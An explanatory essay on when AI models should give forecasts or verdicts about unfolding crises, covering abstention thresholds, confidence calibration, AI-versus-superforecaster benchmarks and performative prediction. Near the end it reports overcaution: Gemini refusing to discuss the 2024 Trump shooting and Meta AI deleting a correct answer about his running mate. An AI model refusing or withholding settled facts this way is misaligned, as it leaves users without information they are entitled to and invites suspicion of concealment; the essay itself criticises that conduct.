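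Silence is also often worse than the calculation suggests, because many users don't start at 50%. Someone who has just watched soldiers announce the president's removal on television might put his survival at 20%. That belief has an expected score of 0.40, and a bare refusal wouldn't change it. A signpost answer mentioning a minister's claim that loyal troops have stopped the coup would probably move the user towards 60%, but it's hard to know how far.

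The stronger argument for stating a probability is that users have different thresholds. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for stating their true estimates, are mixtures of threshold scores like Kalai's. The Brier score is one such rule, and it weights all thresholds equally. In a hypothetical population with one user for every threshold t from 0 to 1, each user acts if the forecast is above t. That user loses t by acting needlessly and 1 − t by failing to act when the event happens. The Brier score is exactly twice the average loss of these users.

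An aid organisation might evacuate its staff if the president has a 30% chance of losing power, while an editor might want 95% before preparing a front page about it. If both are told the chance is 40%, the organisation evacuates and the editor waits. An assistant with an 80% threshold would give neither of them a verdict, even though 40% is enough for the organisation to act.

### Two kinds of doubt

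During the mutiny in Niger, one verified video could have confirmed where the country's leader was. But if the commanders of the troops heading for the capital hadn't yet chosen a side, no amount of reporting could have established which side they would join. Statisticians call the first kind of doubt epistemic, because more information would remove it, and the second aleatoric, because nothing has yet determined the outcome.

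The theory of abstention tends to treat doubt from uncertain outcomes separately from doubt from limited data. Chow assumed that the system knows every probability exactly, so the only doubt left is about how each case will turn out. El-Yaniv and Wiener assumed that the evidence fully determines the right answer, but the system has seen too few examples to learn the rule. In their analysis, when the set of candidate rules is finite, the share of questions the system must refuse shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. Neither assumption fits the first day of a coup, when reports are missing and some of the people who will decide the outcome are still making up their minds.

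If the threshold for a verdict is 80%, an assistant that is 60% confident should not give one, whether its doubt comes from missing reports or from an outcome that is still undetermined. But it should respond differently in the two cases. If reports are missing, waiting an hour may do little harm, and the assistant can search again, look for a source at the scene, and tell the user what would settle the question. If the outcome is undetermined, more searching won't settle it, and the most anyone can offer is a probability. "It's too early to say" is then misleading if it suggests that good reporting could provide the answer by evening.

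An assistant can't always tell which kind of doubt it faces. A commander may have chosen a side last night and told nobody, in which case the doubt is epistemic for everyone else. The assistant can still consider whether anyone already knows the answer. Someone certainly knows, for example, whether the president is in the palace.

### Estimating confidence

Chow's rule takes the confidence p as given, so a designer has to obtain it separately. On a yes-or-no question about the future, confidence in a verdict is the same as the forecast probability of that outcome. An assistant that gives the president a 60% chance of staying is 60% confident in the verdict "he will stay". Most of the research, however, concerns factual questions, where p is the chance that an answer is correct.

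The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence and accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points on average. The ten models' Brier scores, which measure the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, where lower is better. Answering "50%" every time, which conveys no information, would have scored 0.25, better than all ten models. The questions were chosen to be hard, which tends to expose overconfidence.

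A second source is the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer as it writes. These probabilities can be too high or too low, so researchers rescale them using questions with known answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with 1,000 questions and found that the output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did. In a related method, Moon asked the model in a new conversation whether its earlier answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". This probability also needs rescaling before anyone can treat it as the chance that the answer is right.

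Checking whether a model's answers agree requires no access to its internals. In their 2026 follow-up, Kalai's team had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they weren't. When the question included a 1-point penalty for errors, this check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. When the question included no scoring rule, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, which is one reason developers competing on accuracy might leave it out.

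Agreement between samples is a less reliable guide when events are still unfolding. Two samples based on the same search results may both rely on one minister's statement, so they can agree and both be wrong. The share of samples that predict an outcome is also not the same as its probability. If a model estimates a 60% chance that the president stays in office and always reports the likelier outcome, all of its samples will predict that he stays. That consistency shows that the estimate is stable, but it does not reflect the 40% chance that he falls. Asking for a probability several times and averaging the replies avoids this second mistake.

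Conformal methods set the threshold from past cases. Suppose a designer has 99 past coup attempts and, for each, the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The designer sorts these probabilities and takes the tenth lowest, say 30%. For a new coup, the system lists every outcome to which the model gives at least 30%. If the new coup resembles the old ones, the list is mathematically guaranteed to include the true outcome at least 90% of the time. If the model gives 60% to survival and 40% to a fall, both outcomes are on the list, so the assistant gives no verdict. If it gives 80% and 20%, only survival is on the list, and the assistant can state it.

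The 90% is an average over all lists, including those that name both outcomes and so can't be wrong. If the system named both outcomes in 50 of 100 coups, all ten permitted errors could fall among the other 50, where it gave a verdict, and one verdict in five would be wrong. A designer who wants 90% of verdicts to be right has to measure the error rate among verdicts directly.

### When the next event is unlike the last

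The conformal guarantee holds only if the new event is exchangeable with the past ones, as if all of them had been drawn in random order from the same pool. Coups fit that assumption poorly. If foreign forces now intervene more often than they did in past decades, as Nigeria and France did in Benin, a threshold based on coups since 1946 will be wrong for the next one, and designers may not find out until several more coups have ended. Elections and wars also change over time. Models change too, and each new version needs its own calibration.

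Moon's experiments show the effect with a much milder change. A threshold applied to rescaled confidence worked well at t = 0.5 when the scaling was set on questions from the same pool as the test. Moon then set the scaling on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from famous to obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, the transferred threshold scored worse than telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". Both collections consist of short factual questions in English, and last decade's coups probably differ more from next year's than these collections do from each other.

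*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, an assistant that tends to overestimate governments' chances of survival should require more confidence to predict that a coup will fail than to predict that it will succeed, even if both errors would be equally harmful.

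### Whether models follow a threshold

The evidence is mixed on whether models follow a system prompt instruction like "give a verdict only if you are more than 80% sure," which a designer might hope to use as a simpler alternative.

Kumaran and colleagues have the best evidence that confidence influences abstention. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain, and the models tended to abstain on questions where their confidence had been low. To test whether confidence was the cause, the researchers compared the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added the difference to its activity on new questions. Shifting the activity towards high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting it towards low confidence made it abstain more. The models also followed instructions to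 abstain below a given confidence, but only roughly. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in that study when the threshold was only 10%.

Changing the stakes had much less effect in the tests by Wang and colleagues. They told models that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence barely changed. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made no real difference. The researchers then applied the correct threshold themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. This improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, and GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidence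 was too high.

Moon tested the effect of an instruction's wording separately from the effect of its threshold, using 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have increased it. The threshold still had little effect when Moon gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so that they didn't have to estimate it. A jump in abstention after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence that a model is basing its decision to abstain on its confidence.

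Larger models do better but still score poorly. In the 2026 follow-up by Kalai's team, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the consistency check all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. Newer models may have improved, which a designer can easily check by asking the same questions at several thresholds. A model should not answer at 90% a question that it declined at 50%, so coverage should never rise with the threshold. One of Moon's models failed this kind of consistency check on up to 40% of questions.

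For now, the safer design is to get a probability from the model, correct it against past results, and apply the threshold in separate software. Raising the threshold then can't increase coverage, and the designer can change d without retraining anything. This system has a probability even when it withholds a verdict, so its designers also have to decide whether to show it to the user.

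## Checking how far the model's forecasts can be trusted

An assistant should show users its probability only if the number is likely to be better than their own guess. In mid-2025 the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than the best AI systems. By late 2026 tests no longer showed a clear difference between them. But companies and hobbyists had built most of the leading systems specifically for forecasting. The test questions also had exact wording and a deadline, which a user's question about a coup usually lacks.

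### Questions that have no answer yet

If the answer to a question is already online, a model may have seen it in training, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model can forecast. Testers therefore ask about events that haven't happened yet, record the model's probabilities, and score them once the outcomes are known. The research group Epoch AI notes that this removes the risk of the model having seen the answers.

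The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test with 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do quickly. Market questions more often need judgement about one-off events, so they are closer to a question about a coup.

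The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports the July 2026 results. AI systems had matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, on dataset questions in May. By July 17, AI submissions ranked above them on a preliminary table that counts only those questions. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. In April, superforecasters had still led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. A perfect score is 100, and always answering "50%" scores 50.

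The institute also tested whether the leading systems differed from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large 41% of the time by chance. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the institute couldn't conclude that any of these systems differed from the superforecasters. That doesn't prove they were equally accurate, because a test can miss a real gap.

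Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's Warren Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation that the newer models and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions.

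ForecastBench tries to adjust its scores for question difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated these scores from the published data and got −0.022 for Cassi AI's system and −0.017 for the superforecasters. The AI system's lead is tiny, and the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 questions.

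The institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### People and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids both of Good Judgment's objections by giving the same new questions to people and bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, it released a question every two hours, and bots had 90 minutes to answer. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each and could discuss it with one another, and the site hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of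 the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

When the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A negative score means that the bots gave the actual outcome a lower probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the latest season. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 60%.

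| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Hatch correctly points out that Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters in Good Judgment's sense. But Good Judgment also cited a statement that these professionals led the bots "by a large margin", and neither 2026 season shows such a lead.

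Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions, are similar but noisier. People took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 a bot led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but still calls these "exhibition results", not strict head-to-head tests. Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, and few of the spring leaders were near the top again in summer. The autumn Cup runs until January 1, 2027, according to Metaculus (2026), so it has no final result yet.

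Given these results, a company can no longer justify withholding every forecast by saying that AI is bad at forecasting. But it still has to show that its own assistant forecasts as well as the systems in the tournaments.

### Forecasting systems and chat replies

Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It retrieves recent pages and filters out any old or irrelevant ones. Several models make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. In an Astral Codex Ten trial of a FutureSearch system, one forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A chat assistant, by contrast, may run one or two searches and write a single answer.

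Metaculus also runs simpler bots, which are more like an assistant. Each one searches the news, gives a model a prompt of about 30 lines, asks for a forecast five times and combines the answers. The best of them came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as the more elaborate systems overtook them. Metaculus also ran eight models at both a standard reasoning setting and a higher one, which gives more time to reason, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other simple bots at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one. A model's tournament record may therefore overstate the accuracy of its quick replies in a chat.

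Even the simple bots had help that most users don't provide. Their prompt included the current date, the exact rules for deciding the outcome, and an instruction to consider what would happen if nothing changed. An assistant asked only "Will the president stay in office?" would have to work all of this out itself.

General models may catch up soon. In November, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems, and expected both to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. This is one informed writer's estimate, and it applies to models that someone has set up to forecast.

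But users seldom have a professional forecaster to ask instead of an assistant. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* offers a rough scale on which guessing 50% every time scores −20, an average person 0, the best unmodified AI model 20, the best specialised system 30 and professionals 35. Some of these figures come from back-of-envelope calculations, but if they are even roughly right, an ordinary assistant forecasts much better than most of the people who consult it, at least on tournament questions.

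Part of the gap also comes from a product decision. A company could send questions about unfolding events to a slower process that runs many searches and makes several separate forecasts. Someone deciding whether to leave a capital city would probably wait five minutes for a better answer.

### Reliance on market prices

ForecastBench's market questions include the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and that none was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest.

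The institute runs some of its own models twice on identical questions, with and without the market price. Without the price, they typically scored 51.5, barely better than answering "50%" every time. With it, they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it. These models lacked the search tools that tournament entries can use, so an assistant with web access should do better than 51.5. The experiment still shows how much of a model's apparent skill can come from the market price. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some of their written explanations mention those prices.

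Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market. By its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one decision is weak evidence that they notice information market prices don't reflect.

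Quoting a well-informed prediction market is useful to a user if the assistant names it as the source. But six hours into a coup, there may be no market to quote, or only a few people betting based on the same reports the assistant has read.

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, told ten chatbots to consult polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own forecasting model. All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Wheeler then asked again and barred them from using polls, markets or forecasts. All ten still predicted that Democrats would win the House, but six wrongly expected Republicans to keep the Senate.

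The six had put the Republicans' chances at only 55–65%, so the reversal was smaller than it looks. Wheeler's informal test covered a single election, so it can't measure anyone's accuracy. It does show that ten matching answers may be no stronger evidence than one if they all rely on the same polls. Some chatbots also got basic facts wrong without their usual sources. Meta's used the 2024 Senate map, and another counted Maine as a state where Democrats would gain the governorship, though they already held it.

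### The first hours of a crisis

A short deadline alone should not stop an AI from forecasting well, since the Metaculus bots never had more than 90 minutes. But their questions had settled wording, and Metaculus still discarded 30 of its 327 spring questions, some because of problems deciding the outcome. In the first hours of a coup, people dispute the facts that any forecast depends on.

There is little evidence on how well AI forecasts events when news is sparse. Hatch expects AI to do well where data is plentiful and conditions are stable, but says nobody has run a head-to-head test on messy cases, such as geopolitics with little data. The question is therefore open for human forecasters too. De Neufville argues that AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do, citing Preseen's system, which read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. An assistant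 that did the same during a coup could find local reports that most foreign analysts would miss. Ordinary chatbots can't yet do this reliably, as their weaker results on Hindi news questions showed.

Accuracy also varies by subject, but the tournaments are too small to measure this well. Astral Codex Ten's best guess is that bots are slightly better than top human forecasters in finance and slightly worse elsewhere. Metaculus found that its bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions, but warned readers not to give these splits much weight. Its spring questions covered 17 categories. If the 99 questions that professionals answered were spread evenly, each category would have about six, far too few to check calibration on elections or wars.

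Forecasters can also be wrong about a whole subject for years. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. Repeated errors in the same direction show bias, though a single 5% event coming true proves little. An assistant with a good average record may still be unreliable on a type of event that is changing quickly.

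Another weak point is conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one thing if another happens, such as the chance that the president survives if the presidential guard joins the plotters. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there believe that AI systems are still worse at them than top superforecasters. Even an assistant that never states a number makes a conditional judgement whenever it offers a signpost, because it has to decide which developments would change the odds and in which direction.

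### How forecasting tests mislead

Waiting for real events to end is slow, so developers often test the model on past events, asking it to forecast as if the outcome were still unknown. The answer can leak into such a test. If the model's knowledge cutoff is later than the event, its training data may include the outcome. A search may also return a page written or updated after the event, and even a headline containing the words "failed coup" would reveal the result.

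FutureSearch looked for this problem in its own replayed questions. In a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches, it found no terms whose importance emerged only later. But it could not rule out a subtler advantage for models with later training cutoffs, which ranged from June 2025 to May 2026. Those models knew more about the news just before the events, and that helps a model search well even if it doesn't know the outcome.

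The choice of questions can make forecasting look easier than it is. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain. In the Metaculus spring tournament, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved to "no". A forecaster who expects little to change will do well on such questions.

Rare events make a model's forecasts even harder to check. Suppose that 2% of border clashes turn into wars. An assistant that always gives war a 0% chance would have an average Brier score of 0.02, which looks excellent, but it would miss every war. Users are most likely to ask about a clash when it seems to be turning into a war.

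Testing many systems also makes the luckiest ones look skilled. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster making this point about AI systems that get a new attempt every two weeks. In Dominus's analysis, 90 of the 527 entries were either better than the market or not clearly worse. If all 90 had been exactly as good as the market, luck alone would have made about two look significantly better. Two did, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, but both had attracted public attention before the analysis, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

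Scores from different dates may not be comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The scale depends on how difficult the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder.

### Checks before an assistant states forecasts

A developer who wants an assistant to give probabilities for a particular class of events, such as coups, needs evidence of how well that assistant forecasts them.

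1. **Test what users will get.** The test should use the same search tools, time limits and vague questions as the product. If a user asks whether the president will stay in office, the assistant should choose a date and state it with the number.

2. **Control what the model can see.** Past events are usable only if they began after the model's cutoff and the developer has snapshots, each containing just the reports available at one stated moment. Snapshots from six hours, one day and three days after the first report would show how quickly the forecasts become useful. The set should include attempts that collapsed within an hour, which are easy to overlook.

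3. **Compare the forecasts with simple alternatives.** If an assistant's coup forecasts at six hours have no better a Brier score than the 50% base rate, it should give the base rate and call it that. Where markets or polls exist, the developer should run the test with and without them, to see what the assistant adds.

4. **Count the cases behind any claim of calibration.** If an assistant gives an 80% chance to 20 separate outcomes, 16 should occur, but anything from 13 to 19 is within normal luck. With 200 outcomes the margin is still nearly six percentage points either way. The world has had seven or eight coup attempts a year since 1946, so 200 live cases would take more than 25 years. Developers will have to pool coups with related events such as mutinies, and accept that the result says less about coups alone.

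5. **Set a higher standard for near-certainty.** If an assistant makes *n* forecasts of near-certainty and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Sixty successes in a row are compatible with a 5% failure rate, and it takes about 300 to support a claim of 99%. Until it has such a record, the assistant shouldn't go above 95%.

6. **Check that the numbers agree with each other.** Suppose the assistant gives a 30% chance that the guard joins the plotters. It thinks the president has a 10% chance of surviving if that happens and an 80% chance if it doesn't. His overall chance must then be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80%, or 59%. An assistant that answers "75%" when asked directly has contradicted itself, and the developer can discover this without waiting for the coup to end.

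7. **Repeat the tests whenever the model or its search changes.** Metaculus's bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points in mid-2025 and by about one point the following spring.

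## Deciding which predictions to withhold

An assistant that passes these checks probably has a more accurate probability estimate than the user does, but there can still be reasons not to state it. A forecast may change the event it describes, users may misunderstand it, and if it is wrong, everyone who asked receives the same wrong forecast. These reasons are strong for a few kinds of question, such as whether a bank will fail this week, and weak for most others.

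### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Performative predictions can be self-fulfilling, like this one, or self-negating. If an app predicts a traffic jam and drivers avoid the road, the road may stay clear.

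In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect makes accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. Later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that such a prediction exists as long as a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

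A prediction that affects its own outcome can be correct and still do harm. Suppose there are rumours about a bank, and the chance that it fails this week is 10% if depositors hear a forecast of 0%. Every 10 points added to the forecast raise the real chance by 8 points, because more people withdraw their money. A forecast of 10% makes the chance 18%, and a forecast of 30% makes it 34%. Only a forecast of 50% matches the real chance, and 40 of those 50 points come from the forecast itself.

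The Brier score doesn't measure the harm. The 50% forecast has an expected score of 0.25, the worst of any forecast in this example. Telling depositors that failure is impossible would score 0.10, because the bank would then fail one time in ten, and telling them that failure is certain would score the same, because the bank would then fail nine times in ten. Training an assistant only to improve its score would therefore reward it as much for bringing the bank down as for calming the depositors.

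Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions, however people react to them, but that these can be the least accurate predictions available. Calibrated predictions exist even when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in the outcome. Suppose a government reinforces a border town whenever the published chance of an attack is above 50%, which cuts the real chance from 80% to 20%. No single forecast is then correct. Choosing at random between 49% and 51% is right on average, but it gives the town no useful information.

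Tests on past events can't show whether an assistant's forecast would change the outcome, because those events ended before the forecast existed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this effect as a change in the data caused by deploying the model. An assistant could therefore predict bank failures very accurately in tests and still cause a bank to fail by forecasting its failure.

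The theory doesn't show how strong the effect is for unfolding events. Perdomo and colleagues studied models that a company repeatedly retrains on outcomes the models have influenced, whereas a coup or a ceasefire happens once. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) states that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people, but that is too broad to help a designer, since a reader in Oslo who asks about a mutiny in Niger will have no effect on it.

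Some forecasts should change the outcome. A doctor predicts an illness to prevent it, and a famine warning that brings in enough food will look wrong afterwards. The case for withholding a prediction is strong only when the people asking could cause the harm themselves by acting on the answer. This is true of bank runs and panic buying, but not of most questions about wars and coups, because few of the people asking have any control over military forces.

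### How readers understand a probability

The best-known evidence that forecasts affect the public comes from US elections. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two main experiments. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some the candidate's chance of winning, and some both. Both numbers came from the same simulated polls, so 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. The table gives the average answers for that case.

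| What readers saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Readers who saw the probability of winning expected a landslide. Some had confused it with the vote share. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share.

The second experiment tested behaviour. The researchers gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams for five rounds of a voting game. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chances. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw made-up figures for the vote share and the chance of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Changes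 in the vote share had no detectable effect. In 2016, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning the presidency, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points.

Real elections provide some support. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories that used to vote after exit polls came out. It found that voting after the polls' release lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. But exit polls nearly reveal the result, so they are more like a verdict than a probability.

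The forecaster Nate Silver said the paper should not have been published, because its readers were underconfident rather than overconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and could not find evidence that they were underconfident. The table does show some, since readers who saw a probability of 87% answered about 70%. But those readers also expected a landslide, which could plausibly keep people from voting.

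Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen raised a more serious objection. They found the same misreading in their own experiments but no significant effect on whether people intended to vote, even after pooling 854 participants from four studies (p = 0.13). Westwood's team replied that 93% of the people in their first experiment said they would vote whatever forecast they saw, so asking about intentions can't reveal much, and a useful test has to make voting cost something, as the game did. Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election, which still seems right. The misreading is well established, but the evidence that forecasts reduce turnout comes mostly from a game played for a few dollars.

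The same data also give a reason to state probabilities. Readers who saw only the vote share underestimated the candidate's chances by 27 points, while those who saw the probability underestimated them by 17. Gelman, who calls probabilistic election forecasts "a disaster", shows why reporting the vote share without a probability misleads. A candidate polling at 52% with a margin of error of 4 points is in what journalists call a statistical tie, but has an 84% chance of winning the popular vote.

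Much of the problem is specific to elections. A ceasefire has no vote share that readers could confuse with its chance of holding, and a forecast made after the polls close can't discourage anyone from voting. For other events, careful wording reduces the risk. Westwood and colleagues note that people understand frequencies better than the probability of a single event, so an assistant could write "in ten situations like this one, I'd expect the ceasefire to hold in about six".

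### One answer for everyone

Suppose a hundred commentators with equal audiences each make one prediction a day and are wrong one time in five, independently of one another. On a typical day, about 20 audiences hear a wrong prediction. If all hundred audiences instead ask one equally accurate assistant, the average number of people misled stays the same, but all of them hear a wrong prediction about one day in five and none do on the other days.

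A shared error is therefore worse only when its harm grows faster than the number of people who make it. If a thousand people leave a city unnecessarily, they each waste a day, but a million would also block the roads for ambulances and for people who need to leave.

Westwood and colleagues describe a case in which one forecast may have misled many people at once. On the night of the November 2018 US elections, FiveThirtyEight's live model wrongly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House at 60%, based on partial vote counts. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt then moved above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose briefly by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts doubted that the rise in yields was noise, because the only open market was in Britain, where it was 1 a.m., and little else was happening. But the traders could see the same early counts,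 so they may have made the same mistake without the forecast.

FiveThirtyEight soon changed its model, and anyone who returned to the page saw the new number. But an assistant's replies stay unchanged in each user's chat history, which makes an early mistake harder to correct. For rare events, it may also take decades to learn whether a shared forecast was any good. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes a paper in which the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that there have been too few presidential elections to judge forecasts of them.

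An assistant's reach also matters when it withholds a sound warning, because all its users go without it. People act at different thresholds, so their reactions to a probability will vary, whereas a verdict gives a whole city the same reason to leave at once. The concern about reach is therefore mainly a reason to avoid verdicts.

### The costs of silence

People who must decide right away will act on some estimate even if the assistant withholds its own, and odds are easy to find elsewhere. Between August 1 and November 7, 2016, Twitter users shared links to the major election forecasts 281,661 times and links to the major collections of polls 28,416 times, according to Westwood and colleagues. When betting odds already imply a 70% chance of a ceasefire, an assistant that refuses to mention odds protects very few people. This argument against withholding is weaker for events without an active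 market, where the assistant's estimate may be the only one a user sees.

A refusal can also mislead, as several companies discovered after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally on July 13, 2024. Google had decided the previous year to restrict what its chatbot Gemini could say about elections. When reporters asked Gemini about the shooting, it replied, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now." Google said Gemini was "responding as intended", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

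At about the same time, users noticed that when they began typing about assassination attempts, Google's search box suggested Ronald Reagan and Bob Marley but not the shooting. Some accused Google of trying to influence the election. Google denied any manual interference and promised to update the feature. The accusations that Fox Business reported were about search suggestions, not Gemini, but they show that people can suspect a motive when a major event is missing, because they cannot tell from outside whether the cause is a cautious policy, an outdated system or a cover-up.

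The gap was even more visible with Meta's assistant. In tests that the NZ Herald reported that month, Meta AI correctly named J. D. Vance when asked who Trump's running mate was, then deleted the answer and displayed "Thanks for asking" with a link to voting information. A user who sees a correct answer deleted has good reason to suspect that someone is hiding it.

Chatbots that answered freely were sometimes wrong. Five hours after the shooting, ChatGPT denied that an assassination attempt had happened, and Perplexity found "no reports of Trump or anyone else being shot or injured". Microsoft's Copilot did best. It refused to say who was running for president, but it confirmed Joe Biden's July 21 withdrawal almost immediately to people who asked about it directly.

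Whether someone shot at Trump and whom he chose as his running mate were settled facts, so answering either question required no prediction. Google and Meta had restricted a topic, so their assistants withheld facts along with opinions and forecasts. A company that wants to withhold predictions should restrict only questions about what will happen.

### What the companies' rules require

By that standard, Gemini's refusal would also have broken the rules OpenAI later wrote for its own models. The October 2025 Model Spec forbids avoiding a topic just because it is sensitive or controversial, and calls refusing to discuss a polarising event "itself a form of agenda".

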